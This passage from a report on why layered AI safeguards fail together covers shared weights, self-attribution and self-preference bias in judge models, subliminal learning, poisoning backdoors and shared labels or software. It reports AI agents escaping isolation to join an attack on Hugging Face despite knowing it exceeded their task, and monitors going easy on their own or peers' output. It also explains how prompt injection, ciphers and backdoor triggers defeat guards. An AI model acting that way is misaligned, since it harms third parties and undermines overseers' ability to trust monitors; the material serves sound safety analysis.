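The highest error correlations come from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation then rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78.

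The measure inflates these figures. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, scored 1 or 0, so both models' errors contain the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but part of the difference may reflect accuracy, because better-informed forecasters' errors depend less on the outcome. The measure does not as easily explain the finding that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes".

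### Artefacts that look like shared mistakes

Some patterns in errors come from the way researchers run a test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. After adjusting for each model's overall skill and each question's difficulty, the strongest remaining pattern depended on the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the answers to other letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. It was largely due to one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

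Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the answer in all four positions. The remaining correlation between models' errors was borderline statistically significant and depended heavily on two pairs of nearly identical models, one of which was Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. He also ran single models repeatedly, and their errors clustered only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the starting point for the random numbers that select each word) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

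This weakens the idea that models fail together because they lack the same knowledge. It also raises a question about Kim and colleagues' figures, since two models that both choose "A" when unsure will give the same wrong answer without any shared misconception. But that habit would have to be very common to explain why nearly every pair matched more often than chance. Kohli's sentence tests had no answer letters, and reversing the order of the labels left the average phi at 0.40.

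Ali's method first controls for one general skill and the difficulty of each question, then looks for other patterns. If every model fails the same hard questions, his test finds nothing unusual, even though this pattern produces joint failures in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

### From benchmark questions to safeguards

These experiments show that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models make different mistakes, but they do not provide a phi to use in a harm tree. Kohli's judges were wrong about 32% of the time, and at that rate a phi of 0.39 makes two judges wrong together 1.8 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For two safeguards that each miss 5%, the same phi would make them miss together 8.4 times as often as if they were independent. The benchmark does not show whether phi would stay the same at the lower error rate.

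In a benchmark, every model also reads the same text, whereas in the running example the input classifier reads the request and the output classifier reads the answer. If someone disguises a request for attack code as part of a novel, the input classifier might let it through, but the answer would still contain working code that the output classifier could recognise. Different cases are then hard for the two classifiers, as in Littlewood and Miller's extension. If the user also asks for the answer in a cipher, the same case may become hard for both.

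The correlation between models' errors depends as much on the mix of inputs as on the models. A benchmark's questions are fixed, but people who send harmful requests choose what to send. Suppose they learn which tenth of requests is hard for the two classifiers and send only those. These requests are all equally difficult, so phi between the classifiers falls from 0.47 to zero, and a quarter of the requests get past both.

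## Guards built on the model they guard

The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment at least worked separately, but many AI products use one model as both the assistant and its guard, with a different prompt for each job. Both then have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to text. The guard therefore also lacks anything the assistant failed to learn in training.

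### Four ways to get a guard

The easiest way to build a guard is to prompt the assistant's own model a second time. In OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, a tutorial with working code, GPT-4o mini answers the user's question, checks whether the question is about cats or dogs, and scores the answer from 1 to 5 for how far it recommends particular breeds. The program blocks any answer that scores 3 or more. *Output guardrails* describes how the developers of GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, had GPT-4o check each answer in a single call so that they could meet the deadline for a live pilot. If GPT-4o also writes the answers, the guard and the assistant share all their weights.

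A developer can build a guard that is one step removed from the assistant by training a copy of the assistant's base model on examples of allowed and forbidden text. Meta makes its Llama Guard models from its Llama models this way, so a company that puts Llama Guard in front of a Llama assistant may be running two models descended from the same base model.

A third option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the assistant's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The stack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* has two linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations. One reads an early layer and the other a middle layer.

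Finally, a developer can use a guard from another company. Mozilla.ai's guide *Any LLM as a Guardrail* uses an OpenAI model as the guard by default and lets the developer pick other providers. The default gives an assistant built on Claude a guard with a different base model, but a company whose assistant already uses an OpenAI model has to change the setting to get one.

The table gives a rough idea of what each kind of guard has in common with the assistant.

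| Guard | Tokenizer | Learned representations | Blind spots | Following instructions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same habit |
| Fine-tuned from the same base model | Same | Mostly the same | Mostly the same | Weaker habit, if the training covers it |
| Probe on the assistant's activations | Same | Same, up to the layer it reads | Same, plus gaps in its own examples | Cannot follow instructions |
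| Another developer's model | Usually different | Different | Partly the same | Similar habit, learned separately |

Probes are hard to place in this order. A probe has its own job and a few weights of its own, but it gets all its information about a request from the assistant.

### What the guard inherits

A tokenizer splits text into short pieces, usually words or parts of words, before a language model processes it. If an unusual spelling or a transliterated language produces pieces that were rare in the model's training data, a guard with the same tokenizer receives the same unhelpful pieces.

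The model's layers then turn these pieces into activations, and training determines which texts end up with similar ones. If a harmful request disguised as fiction produces activations close to those of real fiction, a guard that starts from the same representations will initially confuse the two as well. Training the guard for its task can correct this, but only for the kinds of text in the training examples. If the base model hardly learned Telugu, a few thousand English examples of forbidden requests will not help the guard recognize such requests in Telugu.

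Finally, a guard made from an assistant inherits its training to do what a text asks, even though the guard has to judge texts that may contain instructions. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that the model should treat only as material to work on, and the guard may obey them as readily as the assistant does. OpenAI (2023) warned developers that guards made from language models have "the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself", and that one prompt injection could get past both. *Same Model Different Hat*, published in October 2025 by HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products, reports that the language-model judges in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit are open to the same kind of attack as the models they protect.

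In a harm tree, an injection that works on both the assistant and its guard is a common cause of two misses. Suppose the input classifier in the running example is the assistant's own model with another prompt, and that it lets through 40% of the harmful requests that the assistant would answer. The probability that both miss a harmful request is then 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, compared with 0.005 if they were independent. If the output classifier and the reviewer are still independent, the whole stack misses 0.0004 of harmful requests, eight times the original figure, even though the input classifier's overall miss rate is still 0.05.

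A probe cannot obey an injected instruction because it only adds up numbers from inside the model, but an attacker can change those numbers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the probe blocked none of the prompts produced by an automated attack, because the attack moved its score into the range for harmless prompts. The early-layer probe was better at telling two collections of harmless prompts apart than at detecting harm, which suggests that it had learned mostly about style or source.

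### What differs between the two

Two safeguards that share weights can still differ. A guard answers one question about one text, while an assistant has to be helpful, keep track of a conversation and decide when to refuse. A fine-tuned guard has also been trained on labelled examples that weren't used to train the assistant.

The guard also has a threshold, which a developer can make stricter. In OpenAI's tutorial, blocking every answer that scores 2 or more would catch more forbidden answers but raise more false alarms. A stricter threshold helps with a shared blind spot only if the guard scores the text above the minimum, because no usable threshold will catch a disguised request that gets the lowest score.

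The most useful difference may be the guard's input. The tutorial's output check receives the assistant's answer without the user's request, so an instruction hidden in the request reaches the check only if the assistant repeats it. OpenAI also reports that some customers give their guards only the latest message, so that a long conversation can't confuse the guards. But such a guard will miss a harmful request spread over several messages.

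### Models that judge their own output

A guard that shares the assistant's weights also has to judge text that its own model wrote. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects judgement by having ten models rate actions either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had taken, or appeared to have taken, the action.

In one test, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated whether the fixes were correct. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its fix in its next reply and to 0.89 when it rated it in the same reply. The ratings of broken fixes rose more than those of working ones. In another test, comments planted in the code led a model to write insecure code, and the model was five times more likely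 to approve that code when rating it in the conversation where it wrote it. When asked about leaks of confidential documents in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 after acting.

Explicitly telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias came from where the code appeared in the conversation, and giving the model more room to reason did not reliably reduce it. In the coding tests, it mostly disappeared when the code came from a different model. This is a problem for estimating miss probabilities, because testers usually run guards on a fixed set of stored examples. In the bug-fixing test, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.99 on stored examples but 0.89 on its own work. A harm tree needs the miss rate on output from the guard's own model, which stored examples do not measure.

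Khullar and colleagues found that moving the material into a fresh conversation avoids most of this bias. It does not make a model a neutral judge of its own work, as Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found. Twelve models judged one another's answers against lists of yes/no requirements that a program could also check, such as passing a particular software test. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues computed

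ratio = (share of its own failures that it passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On programming problems, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, and about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some judges showed no bias, including the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

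GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on the programming problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio of 20 compares small error rates. But if a judge passes 1% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20 means that it passes 20% of its own, and when one model both writes and checks the code, the failures it reviews are its own. Some of this may be a blind spot rather than favouritism, since a model that overlooks an unusual case when writing code may overlook it again when checking the code. The miss rate in a harm tree is the same either way.

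Leniency extends to similar models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are by

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Nine models then judged whether other models' written answers to hard exam questions were correct, without seeing the right answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that is deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, marked 71% of the answers from the 7-billion version as correct, against 67% for Meta's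 larger Llama 3.1. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Other measurements show smaller effects. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with other judges, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that judges that also process images favoured the related model in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. An analyst therefore has to measure the particular pair of guard and assistant, rather than apply a fixed leniency factor to every guard that shares a family with the assistant.

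### Traits that pass through training data

A developer who trains a guard on text generated by the assistant may give the guard traits of the assistant that do not appear to be in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats, and the student sometimes came to prefer cats as well. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in a small Qwen model.

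Later work has weakened the rule often used to summarise the original finding, that traits pass only between models with the same base. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but Draganov and colleagues (2026) obtained transfer between different models by using prompts on a wide range of subjects. The cause is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the risk depends on how a developer trains the guard as well as on which base model it starts from.

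Filtering suspicious text out of the training data would not help, because the numbers looked harmless. Testing the guard for one trait might not be enough either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's. The developers of GOV.UK Chat considered customising a language model for their output check with question-and-answer examples generated by an OpenAI model, but chose a prompt for the pilot. A fondness for cats is very different from leniency towards attack code, so this coupling is more speculative than the others. However, it would be hard to notice, and it is strongest in the arrangement where a guard already inherits the most.

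### Many copies as one component

Running more copies of a guard adds little protection when the copies miss the same requests. Suppose a guard always misses 4% of harmful requests and misses each of the others about 1% of the time because of randomness in how it generates its verdict, for an overall miss rate of about 5%. If five copies check each request and any one of them can block it, the other requests almost never get through, but all five copies still miss the same 4%. The joint miss rate is therefore about 4%, whereas multiplying five independent miss rates of 5% would give about 0.00003%.

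The same reasoning applies to copies that take risk steps. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents managed to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message channel for some hours, over 90% joined. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that this very rarely limited what they did.

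Before the incident, an analyst might have given each agent a 10% chance of joining such an attack and assumed that an attack needed 20 agents. Treating the agents as independent would give a probability of one in 10²⁰. But if the 10% reflects the analyst's uncertainty about how this model behaves in such a situation, either most copies would join or most would refuse, and the probability of an attack is close to 10%. The analyst should enter the model's disposition in the tree once, as a single basic event.

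The agents were linked by more than shared weights. They passed on discoveries and assigned each other work, and many had the same kind of impossible task, so the incident can't show how many would have joined alone. But METR suggests that being copies of the same or similar models helped them understand each other's very terse messages.

Copies sometimes restrained one another. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, worried that this would be social engineering, and asked the others for consent or a veto. METR counts this as a case where ethical constraints stopped the agents. But in another exchange, an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead.

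The investigation had the same problem with its reviewers. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description, and Sol's analysis did not plainly call this malicious or deceptive. A second copy of Sol reviewed the episode and made the error worse by saying that the first might have overstated the concern. METR had no specific evidence that either copy understated the deception on purpose.

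If the input classifier, the assistant and the output classifier in the running example all use one model, an analyst without joint measurements could start by counting them as one component with a miss probability of 0.05, the lowest of the three. With an independent reviewer, the stack's miss probability would then be 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which is 200 times the original figure. Tests of how often the three fail together could lower this estimate.

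### Reasons to use the same model anyway

The main advantage of a same-model guard is that it is as competent as the assistant. If a small guard can't read a cipher or language that the assistant can, a harmful request in that form passes the guard and gets an answer. Khullar and colleagues also measured an AUROC of 0.99 in fresh conversations, which shows that a model can judge its own work very well under the right conditions.

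Using the same model as the guard is also cheaper, because the developer needs no extra training or second supplier. If the check is a follow-up question in the same conversation, the model can reuse computations it has already done and see the whole exchange. However, this arrangement brings back the self-attribution bias, and Khullar and colleagues warn that it probably makes monitoring worse. Copying the full exchange into a fresh conversation keeps the context but takes more computation.

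Some evidence suggests that it is worth building a guard on a different base model from the one it protects. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the guard was a separate network with 8 billion parameters, and the main model it protected had 7 billion. It was the only one of the seven safeguards that stopped most of the first attack, cutting the success rate from 0.74 to 0.03. The two probes on the protected model's activations made no measurable difference. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model, because the guard also checked the main model's answers and had far more capacity than a probe. Under a second kind of attack, the success rate with the guard in place was higher, at 0.19.

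Pombal and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of five judges from five model families reduced favouritism but did not eliminate it, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. Most of the benefit came from including accurate judges, and less from mixing families, which is a reason not to choose models for their difference alone. The benchmark studies also found that models from different developers share many mistakes. OpenAI suggests combining language-model guards with fixed rules or older kinds of machine learning, which don't follow instructions at all. But the layered-safeguard stack included a simple statistical check for odd-looking text that used no model, and it too made no measurable difference to the first attack.

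## Shared training data, training methods and software components

A company can avoid shared weights by putting another developer's guard model in front of its assistant. The two models may still have trained on the same web pages, learned from labels from the same third model, and run on the same server software. A single fault in any of these can affect several safeguards. An analyst who counts that fault separately for each safeguard and multiplies the probabilities is treating one event as several independent ones.

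### Poisoned training data

Much of the text used in pretraining comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can post documents that teach a model to behave normally unless its input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and planting it through the training data is called data poisoning.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, while 100 were too few. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the data an attacker controls, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. For the 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models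 with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in all, including repeat runs and some variation in the amount of clean text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

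Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful backdoor than gibberish output. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. This backdoor switches off the assistant's refusal, which is one of the four boxes in the running example. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually control more closely than web text.

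Developers train a base model further before release, which might remove a backdoor planted in pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then trained the models into chatbots. Three of their four kinds of backdoor survived, at least in part.

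Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean. One trigger was ordinary text that a target's own files might contain. After the clean training, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts with this trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

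That dose was 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens of text Hu and colleagues used, compared with about 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues' 2025 study. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the command some of the time.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), one round of clean preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) switched off a backdoor that researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used similar preference data, but it left their backdoor almost unchanged. A likely reason is that the preference data taught models to avoid harmful answers. The first backdoor produced such answers, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor ran a command that did not appear in the data.

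Suppose the base model behind the assistant and both classifiers in the running example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a backdoor that makes all three let a triggered request through. An attacker who knows the trigger then has at least a 0.001 probability of getting past all three and a 0.0002 probability of also getting past the reviewer, four times the 0.00005 for the whole stack. Ordinary tests would still give miss rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, because the testers don't know the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger and did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

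This example's weak point is its assumption that one backdoor works on all three models. Hu and colleagues tested agents, and a backdoor that makes an agent run a command may have no effect on a classifier that only returns a verdict. However, the same documents can reach models that don't share a base model, because developers collect text from many of the same sites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia.

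In its summary of the study, Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents. It also notes that attackers' main difficulty is getting documents into a training set, not writing enough of them.

### Labels from one teacher model

A guard learns from examples labeled as harmful or harmless. Labeling tens of thousands by hand is expensive, so developers often have a larger model, the teacher, label them. Any consistent mistake by the teacher can then end up in every guard trained on its labels.

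Guards from different teams can depend on labels from the same model. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built a training set of 86,759 examples for their own guard, using GPT-4 to write some of the material and label much of it. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes another guard trained on the same set, with extra labels from GPT-4.1. A third guard, PolyGuard, extends the data to 17 languages (*Opir*, 2026), partly by machine translation (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026). A company that uses GLiGuard to check requests and PolyGuard to check answers therefore relies on GPT-4's judgement in both checks.

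Rao and colleagues checked 500 of the GPT-4 labels against human annotators. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 92% of the labels for harmful requests, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful answers. Miss rates can't be calculated directly from these figures, because the annotators also disagreed with one another and some of GPT-4's errors were probably false alarms. A guard trained on the labels mostly averages out random errors but learns to repeat consistent ones.

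Suppose the teacher always marks one kind of attack code as harmless, and that kind makes up 3% of harmful requests. Both classifiers in the running example learn this error, and each independently misses another 2% of harmful requests, which keeps its overall miss rate at 5%. About 3% of harmful requests now get past both classifiers, instead of 0.25%. If the assistant's refusal and the reviewer stay independent, the probability that the whole stack fails rises about twelvefold, from 0.00005 to about 0.0006.

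Teacher models are not always very accurate. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small guard trained on labels from Meta's Llama Guard 3. The researchers chose this teacher because it had the highest macro-F1 of the guards they compared, at 0.517. Macro-F1 is the average, across harm categories, of a score that combines the share of harmful cases a guard finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A perfect score is 1. The final test used labels from people, or at least labels that no teacher had produced, so it could reveal the teacher's errors. If the teacher had labelled the test too, the small guard would have scored well for repeating those errors.

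A teacher model can also correct a guard's training labels. In *Protect* (2025), a teacher changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly on harmless items that had been marked as violations. These corrections may make the guard better on its own but also more similar to other guards that learned from the same teacher.

Safeguards within a single product sometimes share training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier that Anthropic researchers trained with examples based on the same list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. A model without refusal training wrote the example requests and answers. If the constitution leaves out a type of harm, neither classifier is trained on examples of it. Sharing a constitution also makes repairs easier, because one addition corrects both classifiers.

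Experiments that vary only the training data show how much it matters. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes three guards built on the same frozen copy of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on a different public data set. The table gives each guard's score on the three matching tests (higher is better).

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
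|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each guard did best on the test that matched its training data, so two guards with the same base model can miss different requests if their data differ. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "harmful" in the three data sets, since each guard learns the definition in its own training data. The experiment does not measure how often the guards fail on the same request.

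HiddenLayer found that purpose-built classifiers and language-model judges can share a weakness because they learn from similar sets of attacks and harmless text.

### Training methods

Two models trained on different data may still fail under the same conditions if they learned to be safe by the same method. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended.

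They call a condition a failure mode of a technique if the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it. They picked seven:

- developers refuse to pay the cost of the technique, in money or lost performance;
- AI capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human level;
- a system starts pretending early in training to share its developers' aims;
- AI systems collude with one another;
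- narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment);
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- a system behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations (bad generalization).

For each of the 49 combinations of technique and failure mode, Dung and Mai used the literature and their own reasoning to classify the technique as having the failure mode, not having it, or unclear.

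| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | Trains a model on people's ratings of its answers | Capability jumps, pretence, emergent misalignment, difficult judging, bad generalization |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | Replaces or supplements those ratings with an AI's, based on written rules | Capability jumps, pretence, collusion, emergent misalignment, difficult judging, bad generalization |
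| Weak-to-strong generalization | Trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor | Capability jumps, pretence, collusion, emergent misalignment, difficult judging, bad generalization |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, difficult judging, bad generalization; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and adjusts activations linked to ideas such as honesty | Pretence, bad generalization |
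| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger one learns from the results | Cost, bad generalization |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical entries. Human feedback differs from them only on collusion, because people give the ratings. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the recipe all three share: pretraining, then fine-tuning on examples, then training on feedback. Bad generalization affects every technique except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering share only that failure mode, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

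The table's entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, but they write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. This inconsistency weakens their conclusion that iterated amplification is one of the two techniques with the fewest failure modes.

The entries are not rates. Two techniques can share a failure mode even if one nearly always fails under it and the other rarely does. The count also depends on how the list divides conditions, since splitting one condition into two would make techniques that share it look more alike. To use an entry in a harm tree, an analyst would still need the probability of the condition and each technique's chance of failing under it.

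Some experimental evidence supports this kind of overlap. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which human feedback, fine-tuning on good answers and training against attacks failed to remove a backdoor from a model, even when used together.

In the running example, the shared training recipe most clearly affects the assistant's refusal, but it may also affect the classifiers. For instance, the guard model GuardReasoner was trained much as an assistant is, with example-based fine-tuning followed by preference training. Dung and Mai's comparison leaves out monitoring and other controls that operate after training, so it can't be used to score the human reviewer.

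### Software that the assistant and its guards both use

Models also depend on ordinary software. An inference server loads a model's weights and runs it on incoming requests. A model gateway passes a product's requests to models from one or more suppliers. Developers install code from public package repositories and download model files from similar sites. A company often uses the same inference server, gateway and repositories for its assistant and its guards, whichever models it has chosen.

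He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose a way to measure such dependence when several AI reviewers must approve an action. They list possible upstream faults, note which reviewers each could affect, and find the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve the action. If approval requires three of five reviewers, and three of them read the same outdated monitoring data, the number is one. It is also one if all the reviewers use a model with a tokenizer bug. This smallest set of faults resembles a minimal cut set in a fault tree, where a set with one member is a single point of failure.

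He and Yu prove that adding reviewers can't raise this number if the required number of approvals stays the same. If three approvals are required, a sixth reviewer only creates more ways to reach three. Reviewers built on different models don't help either if they read the same faulty data. The proofs hold for the faults on the list, and He and Yu support them with simulations rather than records of real failures. The number is based on which reviewers a fault can reach, but a reviewer that receives bad data may still notice the problem.

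The effect of a software fault depends on which parts of the stack share the component. If the assistant and both classifiers use one gateway and it stops working, the classifiers return no verdict, but the assistant returns no answer either, so no harmful code gets out. An outage is dangerous when only the classifiers use the gateway and the product lets requests through if a classifier doesn't reply. In that case, a gateway that is down 0.1% of the time adds 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.00002 to the running example's 0.00005. A gateway that silently cuts off the end of long messages is worse, because every check appears to work.

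A malicious change to shared software can affect every box in a harm tree that relies on it. Hugging Face is one place where this could happen. It hosts all the guard models that *TRACE* (2026) compares, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, as well as many of the open models that companies use as assistants. An attacker who could replace model files there would not need a separate way past each safeguard. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's report on the agents' behaviour is evidence that such a site can come under attack, but not that altered guards reached customers.

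The same incident involved another shared component. So many agents got past their isolation that the barriers around them cannot have been independent, although an analyst might have counted a separate barrier for each agent.

Poisoned data can also lead to a software fault. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted makes an agent fetch and run a program that the attacker can change at any time. If the agent's monitoring program runs on the same machine with the same permissions, the attacker may be able to switch it off.

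### Updates released on the same day

A supplier may release a new base model and move its assistant, guard and monitor (a model that reviews activity for signs of harm) to it on the same day. The miss rates that testers measured earlier then apply only to the old versions. A defect in the new base model can weaken all three together, and the team has no unchanged safeguard to compare them with.

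Suppose there is a 1% chance each month of a bad update, which raises a component's miss rate to 0.5. In the running example, the assistant and both classifiers receive updates, and the reviewer does not change.

| Updates | Average miss probability of the stack |
|---|---|
| No bad updates | 0.00005 |
| Bad updates strike each of the three independently | 0.00006 |
| One bad update strikes all three | 0.0003 |

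The harm is concentrated in months with a bad joint update, which the average does not show. In such a month, the stack misses 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.025 of harmful requests, 500 times the usual rate. At a million harmful requests a year, about 2,100 would succeed in that month, compared with about four in a normal one.

The 1% and the 0.5 are illustrative, but the three guards built on a frozen Llama model had scores ranging from 73.8 to 88.9 on the WildGuard test, which is some evidence that a change in training data alone can matter a great deal. An update that adds new labels may therefore change what a guard misses even if its name and base model stay the same.

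A developer can reduce the risk by releasing the guard first and running the old and new versions side by side for a while. This takes more computation, and some safeguards will always be older and perhaps less capable than the assistant they protect.

### What an inventory of components can show

Software companies increasingly keep inventories of the components in their products. For an AI product, an inventory could list the base model, tokenizer, server software, packages, data sets and teacher model behind each safeguard. An analyst could then look for entries that appear under more than one safeguard.

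Shared software and base models are the easiest to identify. A table in *TRACE* names the base model of each guard it compares, showing that Llama Guard 4 comes from Llama 4 and the Qwen3Guard models come from Qwen 3. For training data, the table often lists only "In-house Data". That is the whole entry for Llama Guard 4, and the entry for Qwen3Guard adds only the number of examples, 1.19 million. The two guards have different base models, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether they learned from some of the same examples or the same teacher model.

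Published descriptions of training data can also be wrong. *GLiGuard* calls the labels in WildGuard's training set human-annotated, although Rao and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced many of them. An inventory that copied this description would omit GPT-4 as a source of the labels and so miss WildGuard's link to other guards trained on GPT-4 labels.

Researchers can search for overlap if they have the texts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that at least 27.1% of one Russian test set and 21.3% of another test set also appeared in a guard's training data. Its search compared texts only within one language, so it would not find translated copies, such as the WildGuard examples in PolyGuard. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* therefore warns that a low measured overlap "does not establish training independence".

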